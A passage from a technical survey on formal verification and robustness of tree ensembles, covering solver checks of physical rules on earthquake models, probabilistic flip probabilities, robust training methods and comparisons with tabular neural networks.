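Experts often know some rules that correct predictions should follow, and a solver can check whether a model follows them. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) wrote four such rules and checked them on models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face (an open edge that the ground can move towards), slope,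 and peak ground acceleration (a measure of how strong the shaking is).

- Groundwater: if it is deeper than 5 m, the model should not predict spreading.
- Shaking: stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.
- Distance: more than 2.5 km from a free face and with shaking below 0.35 g, the model should not predict spreading.
- Flat ground: the same as the distance rule, but only where the slope is also below 0.1%.

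For each rule, Kumar used Z3 to search for an input that breaks it. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. It either returns an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists within the range of the data. Besides XGBoost, Kumar tested explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up values from lookup tables that each depend on one or two features. A monotone constraint forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature increases.

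| Model | Accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| XGBoost, monotone in all but slope | 69.3% | broken | proven | broken | broken |
| EBM | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | broken | proven | broken | broken |
| EBM, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | broken | proven | proven | proven |

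The shaking rule is harder to check because it compares two inputs. A direct proof for the monotone XGBoost model took 480 seconds. Checking each of its 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds, and if no tree's output ever falls as shaking increases, their sum never falls either. A model could fail this quicker test and still follow the rule, because a larger rise in one tree can offset a fall in another.

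Kumar also searched for violations of the distance rule by testing the unconstrained XGBoost model on a regular grid of 1.6 billion points, with 200 values per feature. The search took 184 seconds and found nothing, while Z3 found a violation in 0.19 seconds. The model violates the rule only in a narrow region between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, and the grid points are about 0.017 km apart. But a regular grid is a poor way to test trees. A grid with one point in every cell where the rule applies would have found the violation.

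A violation in such a small region, with a predicted probability of 54%, may never affect a real site. Violations of the groundwater rule are more serious. At one input with groundwater at 5.65 m, the model predicts spreading with 91% confidence.

Kumar reports a persistent trade-off between accuracy and consistency with physics. In a wider comparison of 33 models, none combined more than 80% accuracy with full compliance, but compliance was measured only for the shaking rule, on 120 sampled profiles. The other three rules can be enforced more simply by capping the model's score at zero wherever a rule forbids a prediction of spreading, which Kumar mentions as future work. Only four training sites meet the conditions of the distance rule, and none of them spread, so the cap would not reduce accuracy on them. Adding such caps to the EBM that is monotone in shaking would satisfy all four rules,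 because capping the score in these regions can't make risk fall as shaking increases. The effect on accuracy would depend on how many sites with deep groundwater spread.

Z3 was fast here partly because the model has only four features. For the ijcnn1 model, which has 22 features, Chandra and colleagues found that Z3 could not complete the glitch search for any feature within 5,000 seconds, while Gurobi completed it for every feature, in an average of 29 seconds each.

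### Do regions without data matter?

Searches of the whole input space treat every region alike, regardless of how much data it contains. A large ensemble can have more cells than any dataset has rows, so most of the cells that XCount counts may contain no data, and some describe inputs that could not exist.

Suppose again that x1 is an applicant's mortgage debt and x2 their total debt, so x1 cannot exceed x2. Two of the six cells in the toy ensemble are then impossible, because they have x1 above 4 and x2 at most 3. Every class change caused by changing x1 alone involved one of these impossible cells, so the number of cells where such a change is possible falls from three to zero. For x2, the number falls from four to two.

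How much this matters depends on the purpose. Two people who could not exist are weak evidence of discrimination, but an attacker may submit any row that the system accepts, including rows unlike the training data. The earthquake models fall between these cases because few training sites meet the conditions of the distance rule, but a future user may well ask about a site that does.

One response is to restrict the search, as Varshney, Gupta and colleagues did for sensitivity in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, a 2026 successor to the work of Ahmad and colleagues. According to Naik and colleagues, the method finds sensitive pairs close to the distribution of the data and also handles models with several classes. Kumar reports that it works on ensembles of up to 800 trees. But it looks for only one pair, and XCount, which counts cells, doesn't check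 whether they are realistic. To reflect real use, a count would have to weight each cell by the probability that an input falls in it.

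## How likely is random error to change a prediction?

Researchers can also weight cells by probability to study accidental errors, such as drift in a worn sensor, a mistyped income, or slight differences between two tests of the same blood sample. Unlike an attacker's changes, these errors aren't chosen to exploit a model's weak points, so the distance to the nearest misclassified input may matter less than how often an ordinary error changes the prediction.

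Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, call the chance that a prediction survives such errors "real-world-robustness". For a classifier f, an input x and a random error e, it is

R(x) = P(f(x + e) = f(x)),

and 1 − R(x) is the flip probability. The distribution of e may differ between inputs. A temperature sensor can be noisier on hot days, for example, and a percentage can't fall below zero.

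This measures how stable a prediction is, not whether it is correct. Scher and Trügler chose to measure stability because the correct answer is often unknown. They give the example of an insurer that rejects a customer and later has to defend the decision. The insurer could show that slightly different data would have led to the same result, and could send less stable cases to a human.

Later work mostly uses the name probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide for neural networks, describes it as the proportion of adversarial examples among all points within a budget, which in effect assumes that every error within the budget is equally likely. The "robustness against noise" reported in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) is a worst-case measure despite its name, because it counts a test row as robust only if no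 point in a box around it is misclassified.

### Adding up the cells

For most classifiers, the probability that random error changes a prediction has to be estimated by sampling. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (Schweimer and Scher, 2022) calculates this probability for trees in three steps.

1. Divide the input space into cells at the tree's thresholds.
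2. Classify one point in each cell, which gives the class of the whole cell.
3. For every cell with the same class as the input, calculate the probability that the noisy input lands there, and add these probabilities.

Suppose that both features of the toy ensemble have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. From (5, 5), the noisy input lands in the six cells with these probabilities:

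| | x1 at most 4 | x1 above 4, at most 6 | x1 above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 above 3** | 15.5% | 66.7% | 15.5% |
| **x2 at most 3** | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The ensemble predicts + everywhere except in the two bottom corners. To flip the prediction, the error must both take x2 down to 3 (probability 0.0228) and take x1 out of the middle column (probability 0.3173). The product of these probabilities is 0.0072, or about 0.7%, so R is 99.3%, even though the nearest misclassified point is only 2 away.

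For a random forest or an XGBoost model, the method pools the thresholds of all the trees and classifies each cell with the whole ensemble. Averaging the trees' separate results would be quicker but wrong, because it ignores which trees change together. In the earlier example, three trees each output − on a different third of a range. If a noisy input is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, each tree outputs + with probability two thirds, but the majority vote is always +.

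### Which errors the method allows

If the errors on different features are independent, the probability of a cell is the product of the per-feature probabilities, and each feature can have its own error distribution. For correlated normal errors, Schweimer and Scher use a standard numerical routine that integrates the normal density over a box.

The method also allows any distribution that results from drawing correlated normal values and then transforming each feature separately. Such a transformation moves the thresholds but keeps every cell a box, so the method can undo it by converting each threshold to its percentile in the assumed distribution, then to the normal value at that percentile. It also converts each rank correlation ρ to 2 sin(πρ/6), then integrates over the new boxes.

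Schweimer and Scher tried this on six XGBoost trees of depth 4, trained on the Iris data, which record four measurements of each flower. They gave the four features normal, exponential, chi-squared and lognormal errors. Several of the 15 test flowers had a robustness of exactly 1, which normal errors alone could never produce. An exponential error only raises a value, so a feature above its highest threshold can't cross a threshold. In the toy example, if errors could only raise x2, the prediction at (5, 5) would never change.

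### The same distance, a different risk

A second input to the toy ensemble, (9, 5.3), is also of class +. Its nearest misclassified point is 2.3 away in both L∞ and L2, and is reached by lowering x2 alone. For (5, 5), the distance is 2 in L∞ and 2.24 in L2, so both norms rank (9, 5.3) as more robust. But its flip probability is higher, at 1.1% against 0.7% for (5, 5). At (9, 5.3), x1 is almost certain to stay above 6, so an error only has to lower x2 far enough, whereas at (5, 5) two features have to change at once.

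Scher and Trügler make the same point with a tree of depth 2 whose boundary is a right angle. Near the corner, an input can cross the boundary along either feature, which makes a flip more likely, but the distance depends only on the nearer side. They also trained a random forest of ten trees on two of the three Iris species, and the two metrics ranked the test flowers in a partly different order. The agreement varied with the assumed size of the errors. Some of the disagreement may come from their use of a general search that doesn't guarantee finding the nearest point on the boundary, but the toy example uses exact distances and still reverses the order.

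A worst-case proof puts an upper bound on the flip probability. Since no change smaller than 2 in L∞ alters the prediction at (5, 5), an error can flip it only by moving at least one feature by 2 or more. The chance of that is 8.9%, so the flip probability is at most 8.9%. This bound is already loose with two features. With 100 features and the same noise, it is useless, because the chance that at least one feature moves by 2 or more is 99%.

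### How the cost grows

The method becomes slow as the number of cells grows. Schweimer and Scher shrank images of handwritten digits to 5 × 5 pixels and trained a forest of five trees of depth 3, which can have at most 35 splits. Even so, each image had between 5,736 and 48,128 cells with the same class as the image, and the calculation took between two and a half and fifteen minutes per image. They write that random forests also quickly exceed storage limits.

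To shorten the calculation, they ignore cells that the noise is very unlikely to reach. They draw the ellipsoid that contains 99% of the noise, put a box around it, and keep only the cells that touch this box. For the ten images they timed, this left 24 to 3,848 cells and took between 1 and 99 seconds. The result is at most one percentage point too low. In a test on 15 Iris flowers, it differed from the full sum only in the fifth decimal place.

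The shortcut uses a larger box than necessary. With 25 features, the box around the ellipsoid extends about 6.7 standard deviations in each direction. A box extending 3.6 standard deviations would contain 99% of independent normal noise and touch fewer cells.

The grid is unnecessary for a single tree, because adding up the probabilities of the leaves with the right class is enough. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, but if its 31 splits all test different features, the grid has about two billion cells.

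For k trees, the equivalent method goes through every combination of one leaf per tree. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) uses this method, whose running time grows exponentially with k, to calculate an ensemble's expected output. There is probably no fast exact method for ensembles in general. *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)* (2022) proves that counting the inputs on which a forest's vote is tied is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. If every feature is yes-or-no and the noise makes all inputs equally likely, the probability of a tie is that count divided by the number of possible inputs.

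Flip probabilities, like worst-case robustness, are easier to calculate for ensembles with special structure. If each tree has one split and the noise is independent, Horváth and colleagues' certificate calculation also gives the flip probability, apart from the rounding of leaf values. For other ensembles, bounds may be enough. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) calculate upper and lower bounds on the unweighted share of the input space that violates a fairness rule, and the bounds are valid even if the search stops early. Weighting each box of inputs in their search by its probability under the noise should give similar bounds on a flip probability.

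### Is sampling good enough?

The alternative is to draw many noisy copies of an input, classify them all and count how many get a different class from the original. This works with any model and any noise that a program can generate. Scher and Trügler used 10,000 copies per input. They warn that the approach must fail with many features, because no sample could cover the whole space around an input.

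That warning is mistaken here, because estimating a probability doesn't require exploring the space. However many features there are, the standard error with N copies is √(P(1 − P)/N), where P is the flip probability. For (5, 5) and 10,000 copies, it is 0.085 percentage points.

Schweimer and Scher's comparison supports this. They trained nine decision trees on digit images of 9 to 100 pixels and compared their method with testing a million random copies of each of ten images. The results differed only from the third decimal place onwards. They suggest that a difference would appear with more than 100 features, but it is more likely to appear when flips are rare. If the noise in the toy example had a standard deviation of 0.5, the flip probability at (5, 5) would be about 1 in 700,000. Ten thousand copies would almost always contain no flips, and we could then conclude with 95% confidence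 only that the probability is below about 0.03%.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite sample can verify that the share of adversarial examples around an input is below a given limit. A sample can only show that this is likely. The objection doesn't apply to a tree model small enough for the exact sum. For a large ensemble, sampling is usually the practical choice, and it is adequate unless even very rare flips matter.

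### Where the noise model comes from

An exact calculation still gives the wrong flip probability if it is based on the wrong noise. The table shows how the flip probabilities of the two toy inputs depend on the assumptions.

| Assumed noise | (5, 5) | (9, 5.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.5, independent | 0.00014% | 0.00021% |
| Standard deviation 1, independent | 0.72% | 1.07% |
| Standard deviation 2, independent | 9.8% | 11.7% |
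| Standard deviation 1, correlation 0.9 | 2.25% | 0.95% |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 makes a flip at (5, 5) about 5,000 times less likely. Strong correlation between the two errors reverses the ranking, because an error that takes x2 down to 3 then nearly always takes x1 below 4 as well, which meets the second condition for a flip at (5, 5). Correlated errors are common in tables. For example, if one column is a total, a mistake in one of its parts changes the total too. Scher and Trügler found that replacing independent errors with randomly correlated ones clearly changed the results for their Iris forest but made little difference for a neural network trained on radar data.

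Rare blunders also matter. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 and there is a 1% chance that software records a missing x2 as 0. The flip probability at (5, 5) then rises from 1 in 700,000 to about 1 in 2,200.

Some fields have good information about their errors. McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026), in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*, point out that medical devices often have a known error variance, and that repeated measurements of the same person within a short time give a rough estimate. Scher and Trügler studied a neural network that forecast fog at Graz airport from ten weather variables. To estimate the errors in those variables, they used the ten versions of past weather that a European dataset includes to represent its uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were almost certain to stay the same despite the errors, and none had a flip probability above one half. However,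 ten versions are too few to estimate how the errors in ten variables vary together, so the estimated covariance always contains at least one combination of variables with no error.

Adding noise to a recorded value also assumes that the record is correct, and so simulates what another measurement might show. A user may instead want to know whether the true values belong to a different class. The record already contains an error, and if it is unusually low, the true value is probably somewhat higher. Suppose true values of x2 are normally distributed with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the true variance to the total variance, which McCoy and colleagues call the reliability ratio, is 4/5. Given a record of 5, the expected true value is then 7 − 0.8 × 2 = 5.4, with a standard deviation of 0.89. If x1 has the same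 spread around a mean of 5, the chance that the true values behind a record of (5, 5) belong to the other class falls from 0.7% to 0.1%.

When the noise distribution is unknown, reporting results under several plausible noise models at least shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of model. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for this situation.

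### When to use which measure

The worst case is the right measure when an attacker chooses the change. Random error would seldom put a site in the narrow strip where Kumar's earthquake model broke its distance rule, but an attacker with access to the model could find the strip with a solver. The flip probability matters again if the attacker can only guess. With a 0.72% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 100 random attempts would succeed slightly more than half the time.

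When measurement errors are random, a worst-case test can fail a model because of points that its inputs will almost never reach. A hospital can add up its patients' flip probabilities to find how many diagnoses it should expect to change if it repeated all its tests. The minimum distances don't give that number. The hospital may still care about the worst case if a single wrong diagnosis would be catastrophic. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise, which is to train neural networks to be robust to most changes instead of all.

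Improving robustness to random changes doesn't necessarily improve worst-case robustness. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), training with random noise makes neural networks more robust to random changes but leaves their worst-case robustness near zero. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, adding noise to the training data raised the worst-case robustness of tree ensembles for detecting vehicle collisions by up to 10.5% and lowered their accuracy by at most 1.2%. The budgets and tasks differ, so these results don't show that trees benefit more from noisy training than neural networks do.

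Recent work on probabilistic robustness is mostly about neural networks, and studies of trees under random error tend to come from other fields. *Learning entanglement from tomography data* (2025) compares a random forest with a neural network on quantum measurements. The network was more accurate on clean data, but the forest could do better on average once one measurement was noisy enough. The paper's explanation is that a random change to one feature rarely affects every tree. This effect wouldn't protect a forest from errors in many features at once, or in a single feature that most of its trees use.

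*Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM* (2025) studies errors in the model itself. An analogue memory chip stores the trees, and its components vary randomly. Trees with soft splits lost 0.6% accuracy on handwritten digits and consistently outperformed ordinary trees on four tabular datasets. If the variation shifts each stored threshold separately, two nodes that test the same feature can receive different errors, an effect that input noise alone cannot reproduce.

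## What have measurements of tree models found?

Ordinary tree ensembles often fail under very small changes to their inputs, and training them for robustness can help a great deal. How much it helps depends on the perturbation budget, the dataset and the method of measurement.

### The first results

Changing each feature by a few hundredths of its range is often enough to change a boosted tree ensemble's prediction, even though attacks that follow a gradient don't work on trees. Chen and colleagues used the mixed-integer program to find the exact L∞ distance from each input to the nearest one that the model classifies differently. They scaled features from 0 to 1 and attacked only inputs that the model classified correctly. For ordinary boosted ensembles, the average distance was 0.031 on the ijcnn1 dataset, 0.034 on RNA sequences (Cod-RNA), 0.047 on diabetes data, 0.064 on the digits 2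 and 6, and 0.201 on breast cancer data.

Kantchelian and colleagues had already tried to make boosted trees more robust by adding adversarial examples, made with their fast L0 attack, to the training data in each round of boosting. According to Chen and colleagues, this made the ensemble more robust under L0 but noticeably less robust under L1, L2 and L∞. They suspect the cause is that boosting never revises a finished tree, so the trees from the first rounds never learn from the examples added later. In a neural network, by contrast, every new example can change the whole model.

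### Choosing splits for the worst case

Chen and colleagues build robustness into the choice of each split instead. An ordinary algorithm picks the feature j and threshold η with the highest score S. Theirs picks the split whose score is highest after an attacker has done as much damage to it as possible:

choose j and η to maximise min S(j, η, I′),

where I′ is any version of the node's training examples in which every feature has moved by at most ε. Only examples within ε of the threshold matter, since no others can switch sides.

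Suppose a node holds ten examples of each class. Split A sends eight negatives and two positives to the left. Three of those negatives lie within ε of the threshold, as do three of the positives on the right. Split B sends seven negatives and three positives to the left, and no example lies within ε of its threshold. The score is information gain in bits.

| What the attacker does | Split A | Split B |
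|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.278 | 0.119 |
| Moves all nearby examples to the right | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Moves all nearby examples to the left | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Swaps the nearby examples | 0 | 0.119 |

An ordinary algorithm chooses A. The max-min rule chooses B, because a swap leaves five examples of each class on either side of A.

There are 2^k ways to place k nearby examples, and finding the worst one is NP-hard for a general score, so Chen and colleagues approximate it. For single trees, they look for the placement that brings the share of negatives on the left as close as possible to the share of positives on the left, because a split with equal shares carries no information. For boosted trees, they try only the four cases in the table above and keep the lowest score. The true worst case can be lower, so this shortcut sometimes makes a split look safer than it is.

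Training optimizes the score of one split at a time, under L∞. The finished models were evaluated by the average distance to an adversarial example.

| Dataset | Training ε | Ordinary, accuracy | Robustly trained, accuracy | Ordinary, average distance | Robustly trained, average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
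| RNA sequences | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The distance rose on every dataset, from only a fifth on ijcnn1 to almost fivefold on the digits. On the RNA data, it rose fairly little, and the model lost 8.5 points of accuracy. To keep accuracy up, Chen and colleagues also had to use deeper trees in some of the robust models than in the ordinary ones.

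Training for a budget doesn't guarantee robustness at that budget. If the average distance on the RNA data is 0.054, at most 27% of the attacked inputs can have a distance of 0.2 or more, since a larger share would raise the average. Unlike the average, robust accuracy would give the actual share and penalise a model for inputs it gets wrong before any attack.

Robust training sometimes raised ordinary accuracy too. On the ionosphere data (radar signals), a single tree's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 98.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cautious rule may prevent overfitting. The test set has only 70 rows, so the gain is four more rows classified correctly.

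### Exact splits, new labels and evolved trees

GROOT, an algorithm by Vos and Verwer, also chooses splits for the worst case. Gerlach and colleagues describe its choice at each node as optimal, and it needs only constant time for each candidate split. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because with two classes, a score such as information gain or Gini impurity depends only on how many examples of each class end up on each side. In the example above, the attacker can place the six nearby examples in 64 ways, but these give only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of counts. An algorithm can find the worst pair from the counts alone. The whole tree may still be far from the best possible, because GROOT, like ordinary algorithms, never revisits a split.

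Robust relabelling keeps a trained tree's splits and changes only the classes stored in its leaves, to improve robust accuracy on the training data. For example, a tree might split one feature at 4 and 6, giving three leaves, and an attacker might be able to change that feature by up to 1. The training data have positives at 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8 and negatives at 5.5 and 8. Ordinary training labels the leaves +, − and −, which classifies all five examples correctly. But the attacker can push every positive across the threshold at 4, so only the two negatives are robust. If the middle leaf is changed to +, the tree misclassifies the example at 5.5, but the other four are robust. Accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, while robust accuracy rises from 40% to 80%.

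The best leaf labels can be found efficiently for any single tree. Two examples of different classes conflict if the attacker can move both to the same leaf, because any label on that leaf will be wrong for one of them. The task is to find the largest set of examples without a conflict. Every conflict joins a positive to a negative, so the conflicts form a bipartite graph, and standard algorithms can find the largest such set in polynomial time. The example at 5.5 conflicts with all three positives, and dropping only that example leaves no conflicts.

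Genetic training replaces greedy splitting with a search over a population of trees. It scores the trees and makes new ones by combining and mutating the best. The coevolutionary version adds a second population, made up of altered inputs. Trees score well when they classify these inputs correctly, and altered inputs score well when the trees misclassify them. The method needs no gradient and no formula for the worst case, so it can optimize almost any measure. However, a tree's score during training covers only the alterations in the current population, so like the result of any other attack, it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. For a single tree, measuring the distance to each leaf quickly gives the exact robust accuracy, so there is no reason to use the training score as the final result.

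### Minimax regret as the target

Robust accuracy has a drawback as a target. If one alteration ruins every possible model, it dominates the score, and differences between models under other alterations stop counting. Minimax regret, a criterion from decision theory, compares a model with the best that was achievable in each case:

regret(h) = max over z of [ max over h′ of acc(h′, z) − acc(h, z) ].

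Here z is an altered version of the whole dataset, acc is accuracy on it, and h′ ranges over all the trees that could have been trained. Training looks for the tree h with the lowest regret. Suppose an attacker can alter the data in only two ways:

| | Best possible tree | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under alteration 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy under alteration 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

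Tree A has the better worst-case accuracy, 0.60 against 0.58, but its regret is higher, 0.10 against 0.04. Tree A's regret comes from the second alteration, so someone who thinks no tree can do well under the first may well prefer tree B.

However, regret is harder to interpret. A model can have low regret and still be wrong most of the time, if every rival would be too. Regret also depends on which rivals are allowed, so regrets for trees of depth 4 and depth 8 aren't comparable. Computing it exactly requires finding the best tree for every alteration. A search that misses either the best rival or the worst alteration underestimates the regret.

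### Eight training methods and one exact judge

The most useful recent comparison is by Gerlach and colleagues, because they measured the exact robust accuracy of eight methods under L∞ at the same budget. They tuned each method's settings, including the ε used in training, to do well on both ordinary and robust accuracy. They set the test budget using their procedure for finding the ε that lowers an ordinary random forest's accuracy by a tenth. The next table shows six of the methods, with accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it. Each figure is the median of seven runs.

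| Dataset | ε | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Max-min forest | Ordinary boosting | Max-min boosting | Provably robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.83 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
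| Adult salary | 0.0033 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.78 |

"Max-min" marks the split rule of Chen and colleagues, and "provably robust boosting" is the method of Andriushchenko and Hein.

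The most striking result is on the fraud data, where a minute change is enough to make an ordinary forest wrong about nearly everything. Three of the robust methods lose almost no accuracy under the same attack and are about as accurate as the ordinary forest on unaltered data. At such a small budget, robust training probably only has to move thresholds slightly away from values that occur often. The large loss of accuracy that Chen and colleagues saw on RNA data came with a training budget of 0.2, which rules out many more thresholds. So whether robust training reduces accuracy depends a lot on how large a change the model is trained to withstand.

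On wine, German credit and salary data, ordinary models do about as well as robust ones. Gerlach and colleagues point out that tuning an ordinary forest for robustness can be enough on these datasets. Some of the differences are also too small to be meaningful. The wine test set has about 36 rows, so scores of 0.86 and 0.88 differ by one row. About 70% of the applicants in the German credit data are good risks, so a classifier that approves everyone would have a robust accuracy of about 0.70, which beats or equals four of the six models in the table.

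The budgets were less comparable across datasets than intended. The ordinary forest in the table loses about 1% of its accuracy on the salary data, 11% on wine, 29% on malware and 87% on fraud, rather than a tenth on each. The forests in this comparison had newly tuned settings, so a budget chosen for one forest evidently doesn't have the same effect on another forest trained on the same data.

In Gerlach and colleagues' results, max-min boosting has higher median robust accuracy than ordinary boosting on five datasets and the same on the sixth. On fraud, the median rises from 0.03 to 0.41. They nevertheless write that max-min boosting brought no improvement in robustness and that they are unsure why. It does fall well short of the other robust methods on fraud and malware. The four-case shortcut may be one reason, since the max-min forest did much better on those two datasets, although the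 forest used a similar shortcut.

Adding random noise to the training data was the least reliable method. On the ionosphere data, it raised a forest's robust accuracy from 0.83 to 0.88. On German credit, the forest trained with noise had the highest ordinary accuracy of the eight methods (0.78) but the lowest robust accuracy (0.50).

The strongest methods differ widely in training time. On the fraud data, GROOT took 2.5 seconds and provably robust boosting took 47 minutes. *Treant*'s algorithm, which searches over rewriting rules that each use up part of an attacker's budget, needed 48 minutes for the 351 rows of ionosphere data and didn't finish on the large datasets. The order partly reverses for verification. Boosted ensembles were generally about ten times faster to verify than forests, and forests trained with GROOT or the max-min rule took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train.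 Verification time matters because tuning for robustness means verifying every candidate model. Gerlach and colleagues tried replacing the exact check with the leaf attack of Zhang and colleagues and got inconsistent results. They caution that differences in the tuned models' sizes may explain some of the difference in verification time.

### Many good trees, one attack

A dataset usually allows many trees that are almost equally accurate but classify some inputs differently. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose training score is within a small tolerance of the best. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack on the best tree also fools the others. They listed the near-optimal trees for six datasets and found between 100,000 and 1.5 million per dataset. They attacked only the best tree,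 using Kantchelian and colleagues' method with an L∞ budget of 0.1, then measured the accuracy of all the other trees on the altered rows.

Trees that disagreed with the best tree more often on ordinary data tended to do better on that tree's adversarial examples. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four of them. It was weaker on the salary and bank marketing data, where Hsu and colleagues suspect the trees were too alike.

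Part of this is simple arithmetic. For any tree f and attacked tree f̂, they show that

|error(f) − error(f̂)| ≤ share of altered rows on which f and f̂ disagree.

Wherever the attack succeeds, the best tree is wrong, so with two classes another tree is right exactly when it disagrees with the best one. The experiment tells us more than this only because Hsu and colleagues measured disagreement on unaltered rows, which predicted disagreement on the altered rows fairly well.

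A tree can survive another tree's adversarial examples without being robust. In the toy ensemble, the nearest misclassified point to (5, 5) is (4, 3). Suppose a second ensemble is identical except that the thresholds at 4 and 3 are moved to 3.9 and 2.9. It classifies (4, 3) correctly but gets (3.9, 2.9) wrong, so its minimum adversarial distance is 2.1 instead of 2. It would count as surviving the first ensemble's adversarial example, although it is hardly more robust. The same effect could explain why some trees in the salary and bank data did well under attack even though they never disagreed with the best tree on ordinary rows.

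Hsu and colleagues recommend that an organisation respond to an attack on its model by switching to a different near-optimal tree, which requires no retraining. In one experiment, they recorded the accuracy of whichever tree in each group did best under attack. A defender would have to know which tree that is, and an attacker who learns of the switch can attack the new tree. Hsu and colleagues argue that fooling several varied trees at once is harder, and report that switching can still help against such attacks. However, the more varied the released trees were, the more accurately an attack could reconstruct the training data.

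### Are trees more robust than neural networks?

Researchers usually rank tree models against neural networks by ordinary accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared the foundation model TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets, first on clean data and then under eight kinds of tampering. TabPFN reads the labelled training rows each time it makes a prediction, so altering those rows directly alters its input. They retrained XGBoost on the altered rows.

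| Condition | Rows altered | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | none | 0.854 | 0.828 |
| Extra rows of random values | training | 0.845 | 0.821 |
| Flipped labels in the densest regions | training | 0.828 | 0.782 |
| Mislabelled rows at the centre of a class | training | 0.855 | 0.827 |
| Flipped labels near the border between classes | training | 0.843 | 0.819 |
| Cube root of each feature | apparently both | 0.848 | 0.828 |
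| Soft exponential of each feature | apparently both | 0.810 | 0.796 |
| Each value replaced by its rank | apparently both | 0.756 | 0.737 |
| Main patterns shrunk, minor ones enlarged | test only, or both | 0.796 | 0.758 |

TabPFN had a higher average accuracy than XGBoost under every attack, but it was already 2.6 points ahead on clean data. Biloš and colleagues write that TabPFN "dominates on every attack", though XGBoost lost slightly less accuracy from the random rows, the flipped labels near the border, and the cube-root and rank transformations. XGBoost lost more from the flipped labels in dense regions (4.6 points against 2.6) and from the change to the main patterns (7.0 against 5.8). Under the rank transformation, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy includes zero.

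Biloš and colleagues don't always make clear which rows they altered. They state that all the attacks change the training rows, but the cube root left XGBoost's accuracy exactly the same, as should happen if it was applied to the test rows too. A function that preserves the order of a feature's values moves a tree's thresholds along with the data and leaves almost every comparison unchanged. Replacing values with ranks should therefore hardly affect a tree, but XGBoost lost 9 points, so the procedure must have done more than preserve order. It may have ranked training and test rows separately, or given different ranks to equal values. They describe the last attack in one place as changing only the test rows, and in another as changing training and test rows together.

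On 24 of the datasets, they added a conventional neural network and TabICL, another foundation model. These are the losses in percentage points.

| Condition | TabPFN | TabICL | XGBoost | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels in the densest regions | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Flipped labels near the border | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Cube root of each feature | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
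| Each value replaced by its rank | 8.0 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Main patterns shrunk, minor ones enlarged | 8.3 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 10.2 |

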